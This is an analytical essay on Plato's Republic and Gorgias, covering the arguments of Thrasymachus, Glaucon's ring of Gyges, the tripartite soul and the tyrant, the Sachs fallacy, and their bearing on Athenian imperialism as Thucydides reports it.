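Even inside the gang, the argument shows a need for only partial justice. Suppose each of the five thieves can steal 10 drachmas a night alone, and together they can steal 100. Equal shares would be 20 each. If the chief pays the other four 12 each and keeps 52, they all still do better than they would alone. The others may resent him, which is dangerous among armed men, but a gang could last for years on these terms. How fair the chief has to be depends on how badly he needs the others and where else they could go. And like a law-abiding city, the gang will survive one secret crime, such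 as a thief pocketing a ring.

### Injustice inside one man

Socrates then tries to extend the argument about the gang to a man who acts alone. He says that injustice has the same effect wherever it occurs, whether in a city, an army, a family or a pair of men. In a single man, therefore, it will set him against himself and make him unable to act. It will also make him an enemy of just people and of the gods, since the gods are just. Thrasymachus tells Socrates to enjoy his argument and says he will not oppose him, for fear of annoying the company.

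Weiss explains that Socrates needs this step because, without it, complete injustice might still be the greatest power for someone who can do wrong without partners. But the step is the weakest part of the argument. Thieves who cheat one another fall out because each of them loses by it. A man who cheats his neighbour does not thereby cheat himself, and he may carry out his plan with perfect concentration. Socrates would have to show that a person has parts that can wrong one another, and that treating other people unjustly sets those parts at odds, but he does neither in the first book. Even if he succeeded, a man at peace with himself might just be a more efficient criminal, as a united gang is.

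### What a soul is for

Socrates' last argument tries to prove that the just man is happier. It begins with the idea of a thing's function.

1. The function of a thing is what only it can do, or what it does better than anything else.
2. A thing performs its function well by its own virtue, and badly if it lacks that virtue.
3. The functions of the soul are to manage, rule, deliberate and live.
4. Justice is the virtue of the soul, and injustice is its defect.
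5. So a just man lives well, and an unjust man lives badly.
6. Whoever lives well is happy.
7. So injustice is never more profitable than justice.

Socrates' examples make the first two steps easy to accept. We can see only with our eyes, and a blind eye does its work badly. A man could trim a vine with a dagger, but a pruning-knife does it better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this passage as the beginning of Plato's attempt to reconcile Homer's kind of virtue with Hesiod's justice, and as a precursor of Aristotle's argument that happiness depends on the human function.

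The fourth step is crucial, and Socrates supports it only by reminding Thrasymachus that they agreed to it at the end of the argument about outdoing. Anyone who rejects that argument can therefore reject this one as well. Thrasymachus could accept all the other steps and say, as he did before, that the quality that makes a soul good at ruling and deliberating is the good judgement of a successful tyrant.

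"Living well" is also ambiguous, in Greek as in English. It can mean conducting one's life well, as a good musician plays well, or having a life that goes well. Happiness requires the second, but the argument about function supports at most the first. A just man may conduct himself admirably during a siege and still lose everything when the city falls. Socrates needs some reason to think that a soul in good condition is worth more to the man than everything he might lose.

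### Why Socrates is dissatisfied

Thrasymachus congratulates Socrates, with some irony, on his feast at the festival. Socrates replies that he has not dined well, and that the fault is his own, because he has behaved like a glutton who snatches at each dish as it comes round before properly tasting the last. He set out to discover what justice is, but dropped that question to ask whether it is wisdom or ignorance, and then dropped that one to ask whether it is advantageous. As a result, he says, he knows nothing, since he can hardly know whether justice is a virtue or makes anyone happy if he does not know what it is.

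Socrates' complaint is accurate, because he has used "justice" for several different things. In the argument about tuning, a just man is one who does not try to get more than other just men. Among the thieves, justice means not cheating one's partners. In the argument about function, it is whatever makes a soul good at living. A thief may always treat his gang fairly without having a soul in good condition, so Socrates cannot carry his conclusions from one argument to the next unless he has a definition of justice that shows all three involve the same quality.

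Thrasymachus had also stopped arguing in earnest. Before the argument about outdoing, Socrates proposed that they use question and answer instead of exchanging speeches, so that the two of them could be judges as well as advocates. After blushing, Thrasymachus says that he has an answer but that Socrates would call it a harangue, so he will nod and say "very good", as people do to old women telling stories. From then on his agreement is weak evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C. D. C. Reeve thinks that Plato was showing a limit of Socrates' method, which works on people who already believe that justice is a virtue but cannot help a man who denies this.

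Socrates leaves the debunking claim almost unchallenged. He argues that a ruler in the strict sense serves his subjects, but he never denies that the governments of actual cities make laws for their own benefit and call them just. Partway through the discussion, Glaucon says he thinks the just man's life is more profitable. He still wants to believe this, but Socrates' arguments have not satisfied him, and in the second book he takes up Thrasymachus' case himself.

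## Glaucon's ring and the Republic's longer answer

Glaucon complains that Thrasymachus gave in too soon, like a snake charmed by Socrates. He says that countless people have talked to him at length about the advantages of injustice, but that he has never heard anyone defend justice as he would like. So he makes the best case for injustice he can and asks Socrates to answer it. As Anderson notes, Glaucon announces that his case will have three parts: what justice is and where it came from, why everyone practises it unwillingly, and why they are right to be unwilling.

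### A compact among people who can be hurt

Glaucon starts from the view that doing wrong is naturally good and suffering it naturally bad, but that suffering it is worse than doing it is good. After people tried both and found that they could not do wrong without also suffering it, they agreed neither to do wrong nor to suffer it. They made laws and called whatever the laws commanded just. On this account, justice is a compromise between the best thing, which is to do wrong without being punished, and the worst, which is to suffer wrong without being able to retaliate.

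Suppose two farmers can raid each other. A raider gains 10 sacks of grain, but his victim loses 15, because raiders trample what they cannot carry. If both raid, each ends up 5 sacks worse off. If both keep the peace, neither gains or loses anything, so they have good reason to make a compact. But either would do better still if he could raid the other without being raided himself.

Glaucon draws that conclusion openly. In the translation Horky quotes, Glaucon says that anyone able to do wrong who "is truly a man" would never make such a contract, and would be crazy to do so. The philosopher Bernard Williams stresses in "Plato Against the Immoralist" that this makes justice an unstable second best. Someone who became powerful enough would lose his only reason to be just.

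Glaucon attributes his theory to Thrasymachus and others, but Horky points out that there is no evidence Thrasymachus would have accepted it. Thrasymachus said that rulers make laws for their own benefit, and Callicles said that the weak make them to restrain the strong. In Glaucon's story, nearly everyone who makes the compact gains by it, and no one is tricked. His theory also does not depend on there being naturally superior men, since even an ordinary farmer has reason to join the compact only while his neighbours can hit back.

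The theory does not give the strong man a right to what he takes. He breaks no agreement by raiding his neighbours, because he has made none, but they never agreed to let him raid them either. Glaucon calls such conduct injustice throughout, so he is making the prudential claim that it benefits the strong man rather than the normative claim that it is right.

### The shepherd's ring

Glaucon tells a story about an ancestor of Gyges, a Lydian, to show that people are just only because they have to be. In Plato's version, he was a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia. After a great rainstorm and an earthquake, he climbed down into a chasm and found a hollow bronze horse. Inside lay a corpse of more than human size, wearing nothing but a gold ring, which he took. At the shepherds' monthly meeting, he happened to turn the ring's setting towards the inside of his hand and became invisible,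 and the men beside him began to talk as if he had left. Once he had tested the ring and was sure of its power, he arranged to be one of the messengers to the palace. There he seduced the queen, killed the king with her help, and took the throne.

Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would behave like the shepherd. No one, he says, would be so "adamantine" as to keep his hands off other people's property when he could safely take whatever he wanted from the market. Anderson notes that the word is rare in Greek and suspects that Plato was alluding to the anonymous author's man of adamant, or to a common source. The ring hides its owner from the crowd that was supposed to defeat the man of adamant. Its owner also doesn't have to wait until nobody is looking, as Antiphon's lawbreaker does.

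Glaucon's prediction may be too pessimistic, since some people return lost purses they could easily have kept. Even if he is right, the ring would not necessarily be good for its owner. Most people with an unlimited supply of wine might drink too much and be worse off for it. The shepherd also gives up much of the ring's protection when he becomes king. Everyone knows who he is and that he lives in the palace, where he could be murdered as his predecessor was.

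### The just man on the rack

Glaucon therefore compares the two lives directly. His unjust man works like an expert doctor or ship's captain, who attempts only what he knows he can do and recovers from his mistakes. The unjust man commits the greatest crimes but has the best reputation for justice. The just man has nothing except his justice, and he remains just until he dies even though everyone believes he is thoroughly unjust. Glaucon says that the just man will be whipped, racked, chained, blinded and finally impaled. The unjust man will hold office, marry into any family he likes, grow rich by cheating, and be able to afford better sacrifices to the gods.

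Anderson calls this unjust man the "Dorian Rogue", after Oscar Wilde's Dorian Gray, and thinks that Plato invented him. Earlier critics of justice had advised people to hide their crimes, but no surviving text before the *Republic* describes someone whom others honour for his justice because he is so good at injustice. The rogue is an answer to the anonymous author, who had thought a good name very hard to fake. If the rogue can exist, he gets both the money and power that people associate with injustice and the honours they associate with justice. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus adds practical advice about secret clubs and teachers of persuasion, so the brothers evidently think such a man is possible.

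Strictly speaking, Glaucon's test is unfair because it changes several things at once. Someone could believe that justice is a very great good and still prefer the life of a healthy, popular criminal to that of an honest man on the rack, just as someone can value sight highly and still prefer a comfortable blind man's life to that of a sighted prisoner under torture. A fair test of what justice itself contributes would compare two men with the same reputation and luck. Socrates agrees to the harder terms without objecting, so he needs to show that justice is worth more than everything the just man loses.

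### Which benefits Socrates may mention

Glaucon also divides goods into three kinds. People welcome harmless pleasures for themselves. They value knowledge, sight and health both for themselves and for their consequences. They put up with exercise, medical treatment and money-making only for the consequences. Socrates groups justice with health, but Glaucon says most people group it with medical treatment. He wants to hear justice praised for itself, without the wages and reputation it brings.

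Many scholars think Glaucon is separating intrinsic from instrumental value. On this reading, Socrates cannot appeal to any effect of justice, even on the just man's own mind. Terence Irwin concludes that Plato must show justice to be the dominant part of happiness and not merely a cause of it. Anderson argues instead that "what comes from" justice means only the rewards that people or gods give to those they recognise as just. Socrates may then appeal to anything justice would do for a man even if nobody noticed he was just.

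Glaucon's examples are a problem for Anderson, since medical treatment seems valuable for the health it restores, whether or not anyone notices. Anderson answers that Greeks sought treatment so that they could go back to earning wages or winning honour, but he admits that this is awkward because Glaucon has just said that health is good in itself. The answer is strained, but what the brothers ask for supports Anderson better. They want to know what justice does to the person who has it, and Socrates later promises to show whether a happy man needs justice or injustice, whether or not gods and men notice. So the case for justice can include a clear conscience or an untroubled night but not a good name.

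### A soul with three parts

Socrates proposes to look for justice first in a city, where it will be larger and easier to see. His ideal city has three classes: rulers, soldiers who help them, and producers such as farmers and craftsmen. It is just when each class does its own work and does not interfere with the others. He then looks for the same arrangement in a single person, and argues that the soul has parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* examines this argument in detail.

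1. The same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing.
2. A thirsty man sometimes wants to drink and at the same time refuses, because he has worked out that drinking would be bad for him.
3. So his wanting and his refusing belong to different parts of him, which Socrates calls appetite and reason.

The third part is spirit, the source of anger and the love of honour. Socrates illustrates it with the story of Leontius, who passed some corpses lying near the public executioner. He wanted to look and was disgusted with himself for wanting to. After a struggle he ran up to them with his eyes wide open and angrily told his eyes to take their fill. He was angry at his appetite, so the anger must have come from another part of him.

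Each part of the soul has its own work. Reason should rule, because it can learn what is good for each part and for the whole. Spirit should support reason's decisions despite pain and pleasure, and appetite should accept being governed. A man is just when all three parts do their own work, and unjust when they interfere with one another. Socrates has now explained how a single man can be at odds with himself, an explanation his argument with Thrasymachus lacked.

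Socrates compares justice in the soul with health in the body. Glaucon agrees at once that if no amount of food, drink or power makes life worth living with a ruined body, it can hardly be worth living with a ruined soul. But the unjust man feels very well, unlike a man with a diseased liver. Socrates seems to know that he has more to prove, and after a long discussion of philosopher-rulers he returns to the question in the eighth and ninth books.

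### The tyrant among his slaves

Socrates arranges people in order of decline. The best is the philosopher, who is ruled by reason and fit to be a king. Below him come the man who lives for honour, the man who lives for money, the "democratic" man who treats all his desires as equal, and the tyrannical man. Everyone has some lawless appetites, Socrates says, but in most people they appear only in dreams. Bad company gives the future tyrant a ruling passion that takes charge of his other desires, and Plato describes it as a monstrous winged thing. The tyrant then does while awake what he used to do only in his sleep. He spends what he has, borrows more, robs his parents, then turns to burglary and the plunder of temples.

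Socrates' first proof that the just life is happier compares the tyrannical man's soul with a city under a tyrant. Such a city is enslaved, although a few of its worst citizens are masters. Similarly, the tyrannical man is a slave to the worst part of his soul and is the least able of anyone to do what he wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this makes him miserable. His appetites have no limit, so he always has some that he cannot satisfy, or can satisfy only by frustrating other appetites. He regrets what he missed and fears missing more. He also has no friends, because he flatters people while he needs something and drops them once he has it.

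In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that a man of this character is unhappier still if he actually comes to rule a city. To explain why, he imagines a rich man with fifty slaves. This man is not afraid of them, because the whole city would come to his aid. But if a god carried him off with his family and slaves to a desert with no other free men, he would be terrified that his slaves would kill him. He would have to flatter some of them and promise them freedom. If the god then surrounded him with neighbours who would not tolerate slavery, he would be in worse danger. Socrates thinks that a tyrant lives like this in his own city. He is the only man there who cannot travel or go to festivals, and he stays hidden in his house.

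The slaveholder's case is the best part of this proof. It shows that one man's power over many usually depends on other people's support, and that a tyrant has lost much of that support. This also applies to the shepherd with the ring, who has to govern Lydia in full view of its people.

However, Socrates has not compared the two lives that Glaucon described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he does not put the best soul in the worst circumstances or the worst soul in the best ones. The rogue also has little in common with the tyrannical man. The rogue plans ahead, knows his limits, and controls his appetites well enough to keep up his reputation for a lifetime, which a man who robs temples whenever he wants money could never do.

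### Two proofs about pleasure

The remaining two proofs concern pleasure. In one, Socrates says that a lover of wisdom, a lover of honour and a lover of money will each call his own life the most pleasant. He argues that the best judge is the person with the most experience, intelligence and skill in argument. The philosopher has enjoyed food, money and some honour since childhood, but the money-lover has never experienced the pleasure of understanding how things are. Socrates concludes that we should trust the philosopher, who says that his own life is the most pleasant.

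The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this argument against the complaint that a philosopher has never lived as a committed money-lover. It replies that the philosopher only needs more experience of the money-lover's pleasures than the money-lover has of the philosopher's. That is fair, but the argument also assumes that both men are judging the same thing. A man who has eaten both olives and figs can tell me which he prefers, but I may still enjoy the other more.

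The other proof distinguishes real pleasure from relief. Between pleasure and pain there is a calm state that is neither, and people coming out of pain mistake this calm for pleasure. Socrates thinks most bodily pleasures, including the most intense, are relief from pain. Eating, for example, is so enjoyable mainly because it ends hunger. Learning fills the soul with something more lasting and does not have to begin in pain. Socrates calls this proof the unjust man's greatest and most decisive fall, using a term from wrestling.

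This is partly true. A man who must be hungry, thirsty or frustrated before he can enjoy his pleasures has to suffer for them, as the man with the leaking jars did in the *Gorgias*. But learning can be painful too, and part of the pleasure of solving a problem after weeks of work is relief. More seriously, both proofs show at most that philosophy is pleasant. They don't show that justice is, since an astronomer who embezzled his ward's inheritance to buy instruments would enjoy the stars as much as an honest one.

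Socrates ends by calculating how much more pleasantly the philosopher-king lives than the tyrant. He counts inclusively, as Greeks usually did.

1. Counting back from the tyrant, the democratic man is second and the money-lover is third.
2. Counting back from the money-lover, the lover of honour is second and the king is third.
3. The distance between tyrant and king is therefore 3 × 3 = 9.
4. Socrates treats 9 as a length and raises it to a solid: 9 × 9 × 9 = 729.

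In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates calculates that the king lives 729 times more pleasantly than the tyrant. "What a wonderful calculation!" says Glaucon in Jowett's translation. Socrates replies that it is also true, and that the number suits human life if days, nights, months and years do. The Pythagorean philosopher Philolaus reckoned the year at 364½ days, and adding the same number of nights gives 729.

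The figure depends too much on how Socrates calculates it to be a measurement. If he had counted the steps between the men instead of the men themselves, the distance would have been 2 × 2 = 4, and its cube 64. He gives no reason for multiplying the two distances instead of adding them, or for cubing the result. The ranking itself comes from his earlier arguments, and the arithmetic will not convince anyone who doubts them. Plato was probably at least half joking, though he may have seriously thought that the gap was enormous.

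### Has Socrates changed the subject?

In a famous 1963 article, "A Fallacy in Plato's *Republic*", David Sachs argued that none of this answers Thrasymachus and the brothers, because they had asked about justice in the ordinary sense of not doing certain things, such as stealing, cheating and killing, while Socrates replied with a different conception of justice, as good order among the parts of the soul. Penner's *Platonic Justice and What We Mean by 'Justice'* sets out the argument Sachs attributes to Plato.

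1. People with well-ordered souls are always happier than people with badly ordered ones, whatever the latter get away with.
2. So the just are always happier than the unjust.
3. So Thrasymachus, Glaucon and Adeimantus are wrong to think that successful wrongdoers are happier than the just.

"Just" has to mean "having a well-ordered soul" in the step from 1 to 2, and "not stealing, cheating or killing" in the step from 2 to 3. The conclusion does not follow unless people who are just in one sense are also just in the other.

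*Minding the Gap* (2005), a blog post on the dispute, separates two links that Plato might need, one that everyone with an ordered soul behaves justly in the ordinary sense, and the other that everyone who is just in the ordinary sense has an ordered soul. Sachs demanded both, but the second demand seems too strong. Vlastos points out in *Platonic Studies* that doing one or more just acts is not the same as being a just man. A shopkeeper who gives honest change because he fears inspectors need not have an ordered soul. *Justice and the Supposed Fallacy of Irrelevance in Plato's Republic* (2020) likewise argues that Plato does not have to show that ordinary justice implies harmony in the soul.

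The argument depends on the first link, but Socrates spends only a few lines on it. He asks Glaucon whether a man with an ordered soul would embezzle a deposit of gold, rob a temple, betray his friends or his city, break an oath, commit adultery or neglect his parents. Glaucon says that nobody would be less likely to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no real argument here and suggests treating the claim as a bold empirical hypothesis that many psychologists would have to test. It adds that justice requires helping people as well as leaving them alone, and that Socrates does not discuss whether people with ordered souls will help others.

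Penner rejects the charge altogether. Before the physician Hippocrates, he says, Greeks called epilepsy the Sacred Disease and thought a god or spirit caused it. When parents sent for help with a child's seizures, they wanted help with whatever the disease really was, even if they were wrong about it. A doctor who treated the brain would not have changed the subject. In the same way, Thrasymachus was talking about whatever justice really is. If Plato is right that justice is an order in the soul, Thrasymachus was talking about that order.

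This shows that Plato's account of justice could be right even if it surprises us. But the parents could recognise the doctor's success because the child stopped having seizures. If a doctor called the Sacred Disease a disorder of the feet, and cured the child's feet but not the seizures, they would rightly say that he had treated something else. Likewise, Plato has found what justice is only if people who have it don't rob or murder their neighbours, so his defender still needs the first link. Penner himself accepts that Plato must give his readers at least an initial case for an account so far from what they expected.

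### Why an ordered soul might not steal

The usual way to supply that link is to say that people do wrong because of desires an ordered soul lacks. They steal because they want more money than they need, commit adultery out of lust, and kill in anger. In Book 6, Socrates compares desire to a stream. When it runs strongly towards learning, less of it flows towards money and the body. He also traces war to excessive desire. The citizens of his first, simple city live within their needs, but once they want couches, perfumes and pastries, they must take some of their neighbours' land.

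This explains much ordinary crime. A philosopher who wants bread, a cloak and time to think has little use for the ring. But even modest needs can bring people into conflict. If two temperate men are starving and only one has bread, the other has a motive to take it. *SACHSの“FALLACY”についてのいくつかの解釈の方向*, a Japanese survey of the replies to Sachs, reports an exchange on this point. Richard Kraut argued that Plato's ideal city has enough for everyone, so nobody in it has a motive to steal. Julia Annas answered that Thrasymachus was speaking of the actual world, where people compete for scarce goods, and that Socrates has to show that justice pays there. In a city of plenty, she added, nobody would need a complicated theory of justice to solve Thrasymachus' problem. Annas is right, because Glaucon's challenge concerns a just man who is losing everything he has.

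Scholars have looked for something in an ordered soul that would positively move it to act justly. Some find it in the philosopher's knowledge of the Forms, the perfect and unchanging realities that Plato thinks lie behind the visible world. A man who understands their order may want to produce order around him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Socrates means this, since he says eight times that philosophers in the ideal city must be compelled to rule. They would rather keep studying. So their knowledge may keep them from plundering the city but give them little desire to look after it.

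The encyclopedia's preferred solution, which it associates with Eric Brown, starts from education. Long before the future guardians can reason about good and bad, stories and music teach them to love what is fine and hate what is shameful. Socrates compares the effect to a dye that no washing can remove. A properly ordered soul requires this upbringing, and anyone who has had it will do what is right. This gives Plato the most natural link between the two kinds of justice, but it makes just conduct depend on what people learned as children to find shameful as well as on how their souls are ordered.

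### A conqueror who sleeps well

A hypothetical general eats what his soldiers eat, drinks little and never loses his temper. He keeps his word to his officers and divides the spoils fairly. After ten years of careful planning, he invades a neighbouring valley, kills the men who resist, and enslaves everyone else. He does this because he wants to rule the valley, not because he wants its people's silver. He thinks it a fine thing to have done and has no regrets.

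The general lacks the appetites that the usual reply blames for injustice, so Plato has to find some other disorder in him, most obviously in spirit. Socrates could say that the general lives for honour and victory, and that his reason serves this ambition instead of governing it. By Plato's definition, his soul is then unjust, however calm it is. But Socrates also has to show that the general is unhappy, and the proof about the tyrant does not show this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that, in favourable circumstances, someone who seeks honour above all can consistently do what he wants, without regret, frustration or fear. It defends the philosopher by arguing that his success is more secure because it depends less on circumstances. The general can lose his army, which is a real disadvantage, but this risk gives him a reason to choose carefully which valleys he invades,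 as he has done so far.

The proofs about pleasure do not help much either. They may show that the general would have been happier as a philosopher, but he is a soldier of fifty who must choose between invading the valley and going home. Socrates has not shown that he would enjoy going home more.

Alternatively, suppose that reason does govern the general, and that he invades because he has concluded, after much thought, that ruling is best for him. Socrates would reply that reason rules properly only when it knows what is good, and that the general's reason is mistaken. He may well be right, but he would have to explain the mistake without assuming that conquest is unjust and injustice bad for the soul, since that is what he set out to prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the good that philosophers come to know is unity, and their actions are good when they keep the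 soul united. But the invasion has not divided the general's soul, and if anything, ten years of working towards a single aim have made it more united.

Only the reply from education clearly counts against him. If his teachers had made him hate killing peaceful neighbours as he hates cowardice, he would not have invaded, or at least not without an inner struggle. But other teachers could have brought up an equally disciplined boy to admire conquest. Both boys would have learned to control their appetites and to obey reason as they understood it. They would differ in what they had learned about other people, and Plato says very little about that in his account of the three parts of the soul.

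The soldiers of Plato's ideal city raise the same difficulty. They have the best upbringing he could devise, and in Book 5 Socrates forbids them to enslave Greeks, burn Greek houses or ravage Greek land. Glaucon agrees, and adds that they should treat barbarians as Greeks now treat one another. Socrates does not object, and neither suggests that burning a Persian village would harm a soldier's soul.

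## Does an answer to Callicles also answer the Athenians?

Plato's longest arguments for justice concern individuals and their souls, whereas the Athenian envoys at Melos spoke for a city. The envoys may also have claimed something that Callicles did not. The table compares them with the four later speakers. Glaucon presents other people's case rather than his own.

| Speaker | Who the strong are | Claims | Appeal to nature | What he calls just |
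|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Athenian envoys | Any man, city or god with power over others | Descriptive, with a prudential remark about Sparta | Yes, as a necessity that excuses | They give no definition, but say that justice is in question only between equals in power |
| Antiphon | Nobody in particular; anyone can act without witnesses | Prudential | Yes, to show what harms or benefits a person | Keeping the rules of one's own city |
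| Callicles | A few wise and brave men, whom the many hold down | Normative, prudential, descriptive, and debunking of ordinary justice | Yes, as a standard of right | By nature, that superior men have more; by convention, equal shares |
| Thrasymachus | The government of each city, above all a tyrant | Debunking and prudential | No | The advantage of the stronger; another person's good |
| Glaucon | Anyone who can do wrong without suffering it | Prudential | Yes, to show what people want | Keeping a compact neither to do wrong nor to suffer it |

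Only Callicles plainly makes the normative claim. Thrasymachus' first formula sounds like it, but he calls the successful tyrant unjust. Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Does the Melian Dialogue serve as an emphatic continuation*, writes that Athens' conquests confirmed the views of both Thrasymachus and Callicles. They could hardly confirm both, since Thrasymachus would have called the conquest of Melos unjust but profitable, and Callicles would have called it just by nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two men "by no means interchangeable", though readers easily assume they share a position because the *Gorgias* can look like a rehearsal for the *Republic*.

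Callicles and the envoys also appeal to nature in different ways. Hume objected to inferring what ought to be from what is. His objection is a serious problem for Callicles, but not for the envoys, who never say that Athens ought to rule.

The envoys are closer to Glaucon than to Callicles. They assert without explanation that justice is in question only between equals in power. Glaucon's compact would explain this, because a city that cannot hurt Athens has nothing to offer it in exchange for restraint. The Melians in effect proposed such a compact when they appealed to a common protection, but the envoys preferred to take the risk of doing without it.

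### A city that rules like a tyrant

Athenian leaders themselves gave a reason for applying Plato's arguments to their city. In 430 BC, with plague in Athens and its farmland in ruins, Pericles told the assembly that it was too late to give up the empire. In Crawley's translation of Thucydides, Pericles calls the empire a tyranny and says that "to take it perhaps was wrong, but to let it go is unsafe". The Greek is slightly milder, with "like a tyranny", but the word Crawley translates as "wrong" is the ordinary word for "unjust".

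Three years later, Cleon left out the "like" when he urged the assembly to carry out its sentence on Mytilene. In the third book of Thucydides, he tells the Athenians that their empire is a despotism over unwilling subjects who plot against them. He says these subjects obey because Athens is stronger, and that pity will not make them grateful. Recht (2022), in *Thucydides at Melos*, finds the same comparison in a speech an Athenian gave in Sicily about a year after Melos fell.

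None of these speakers says that Athens has a right to its tyranny, and Pericles comes close to admitting that it had none. He and Cleon argue from the danger to Athens, so they belong with the envoys in the table rather than with Callicles.

Their comparison of the empire to a tyranny invites Plato's reply about tyrants. Socrates imagines a slaveholder alone in the desert with fifty slaves. Like Pericles, the slaveholder fears the people he rules, but he would promise some of them freedom to save his life, while Pericles thinks it safer to hold on to the empire. The tyrant in the *Republic*, however, suffers mainly because he lives among the people he has wronged, whereas an Athenian citizen lived among other citizens. Cleon complains that the Athenians misjudge their allies because they do not fear or plot against one another in daily life. If he is right, an Athenian could enjoy a tyrant's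 income without living in a tyrant's fear. The empire as a whole had something to fear, but that fear was spread among tens of thousands of men who could still go out freely, to the theatre for example.

### Has a city a soul?

In the *Republic*, Plato gives two reasons for treating cities and souls alike. The first is that cities get their character from their people. Socrates says it would be ridiculous to suppose that the Thracians and Scythians are known for their high spirit for any other reason. The second is that a city and a soul have the same three parts.

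In a 1973 essay on the analogy between city and soul, Bernard Williams argued that these two ideas conflict. If a city is just because its people are, then reason must rule the souls of the shoemakers in Plato's city. Yet Plato describes producers like them as people whose appetites the rulers must control. If all that makes the city just is that each class keeps to its work, we can infer little from the city's justice about any shoemaker's soul.

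The difficulty is worse for Athens, because Socrates' case against injustice depends on someone being unhappy. A man torn between two desires suffers because he has both. When the rich and poor of a city fight, people on both sides suffer, but the city itself is not a further sufferer. A defender of Plato therefore has to show that conquest harms the conquerors as individuals. The likeness in structure between city and soul does not show this, although it may suggest where to look for the harm.

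Late in Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates tells Callicles that people praise Pericles and the other builders of the empire for making Athens great, but do not see that the city is swollen and festering. He says these men filled it with harbours, dockyards, walls, tribute and similar rubbish, without regard for temperance or justice. He also repeats a charge that Pericles made the Athenians lazy, cowardly, talkative and greedy by introducing public pay. When the illness breaks out, he says, the Athenians will lose what they originally had as well as what they acquired, and will blame their current advisers, perhaps Callicles himself or Alcibiades.

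This argument concerns the character of citizens, so it avoids Williams' difficulty. It is also Plato's most direct answer to Athenian imperialism, though he gives very little evidence for his diagnosis.

### Whether greed abroad breeds faction at home

Thucydides supplies some of that evidence. In the year after the attack on Melos, Alcibiades urged the Athenians to invade Sicily. Thucydides says Alcibiades hoped to conquer Carthage too, and to gain money and fame. Many citizens feared that he wanted to become a tyrant, and his enemies had him recalled to stand trial. He escaped to Sparta and advised it on how to defeat Athens. The expedition ended in disaster in 413 BC, and oligarchs overthrew the democracy two years later. In his second book, Thucydides says that private ambition ruined Pericles' successors, and that Athens gave in only after internal quarrels had brought it down.

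The pattern fits Plato's diagnosis well. Men whose city admires them for helping it take more than its share abroad may well want more than their own share at home. Recht finds a related strain in the speeches. He argues that the Athenians' democracy relied on a sense of fairness that was incompatible with their empire, and that this gave them a bad conscience. Cleon was asking them to be one sort of people in the courts and another sort towards Mytilene.

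However, Athens had ruled an empire for more than sixty years without a civil war. Plague, defeat in Sicily and Persian money for the Spartan fleet all helped to break that empire. Factional conflict in Athens followed the city's failures more closely than its conquests. If the Sicilian expedition had succeeded, Alcibiades might have come home rich and popular, but it is impossible to say whether he would then have made himself a tyrant.

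Sparta is a harder case for Plato. It lived off the labour of the helots, a subject population that greatly outnumbered its citizens. Recht argues that this threat held the citizens together, because with enemies inside their own territory they had to be tough, restrained and trustworthy towards one another. Here injustice towards outsiders strengthened justice among the citizens. The envoys had noticed the result when they called the Spartans very virtuous among themselves. Spartan armies could not safely stay away from home for long, but the arrangement lasted some three centuries, until the Thebans freed the helots of Messenia.

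Socrates' example of the gang of thieves had already shown that a group needs justice only among its own members. Even the city that Plato designed to be perfectly just follows this principle in its foreign policy. In the fourth book of the *Republic*, Adeimantus asks how a city without wealth could fight a rich one. Socrates answers that if it faced two rich enemies, it could tell one of them that it has no use for gold and silver, and offer them the plunder if they join the war against the other. He does not ask whether the victims deserve it. Shortly afterwards, he says that the city may grow as long as it remains one city, but he does not say there whose land it would grow into.

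So Plato has an argument against a conquest that divides the conquerors, but it has little force against a united city that takes a small island and shares out the land by lot, just as it has little force against the disciplined general.

### What happened to Athens

The envoys had told the Melians that if the empire fell, Athens would have less to fear from Sparta than from its own subjects. Within twelve years, in 405 BC, the Spartans destroyed the Athenian fleet. The historian Xenophon, who continued Thucydides' unfinished work, writes that nobody in Athens slept the night the news arrived, because the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and several other peoples. The Spartan commander Lysander gathered the surviving Melians and gave them back their island.

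Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy Athens. Sparta refused, saying that it would not enslave a city that had done Greece great service in its worst danger, the Persian invasion. The envoys' forecast was more or less right. But Sparta's public reason was a debt of gratitude, the kind of claim that the envoys had refused to discuss at Melos. Sparta may have had other motives, such as keeping Thebes weak, but the Athenians were still glad of the argument.

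### Replies to a claim of necessity

Even if Socrates could prove that conquest makes every conqueror miserable, the Athenian envoys could accept the proof and still say that the strong always rule where they can. The proof would not show that people will stop conquering, just as proof that drunkenness ruins the liver does not show that people will stop drinking.

Socrates' argument with Polus gives him a better reply. If people do everything for the sake of some good, a city conquers because its citizens believe conquest is good for them. People sometimes change such beliefs, as the Athenians did overnight about Mytilene. The envoys' law would then describe a very common mistake, which is a poor excuse for killing anyone. This reply depends on Socrates' theory that nobody knowingly chooses what is bad for him. Someone who thinks the love of power can overcome good judgement will reject that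 theory, and the Athenians at Sparta had said that honour, fear and interest overcame them.

Pericles appeals to a different kind of necessity, saying only that it is unsafe to let the empire go. Socrates told Callicles that a man should not care above all about how long he lives. A man can apply this to himself and accept death rather than do wrong, but it is much harder for an assembly to apply. If the Athenians gave up the empire and their former subjects took revenge, the dead would include children who had never voted on anything. Anyone who decides for others has a reason for caution that Socrates, choosing for himself, did not have. This supports Pericles' case for keeping the empire, but it helps the envoys much less, because Melos had never been part of it.

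Plato's claim in the *Laws* that the gods rule as guardians does address the envoys' own argument about the gods, but it depends on his proof that such gods exist.

### Had Plato read Thucydides?

Plato never names the historian Thucydides. The Thucydides mentioned in the *Meno* is a politician who opposed Pericles. According to the dissertation *Plato and Thucydides on Athenian imperialism*, scholars have done surprisingly little work on the connections between the two writers. Nietzsche was an exception, and preferred Thucydides to Plato.

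Plato could certainly have read Thucydides, who probably died around 400 BC, before Plato wrote the *Gorgias*. The classicist Harvey Yunis has argued that Plato knew his work. Plato's *Menexenus* contains a mock funeral speech, which Socrates says was made partly from leftovers of Pericles' own. In the *Republic*, Socrates says a young man's bad companions rename his vices, calling insolence good breeding and shamelessness courage. Thucydides had written in his third book that people in the civil war at Corcyra changed the usual names of things in much the same way.

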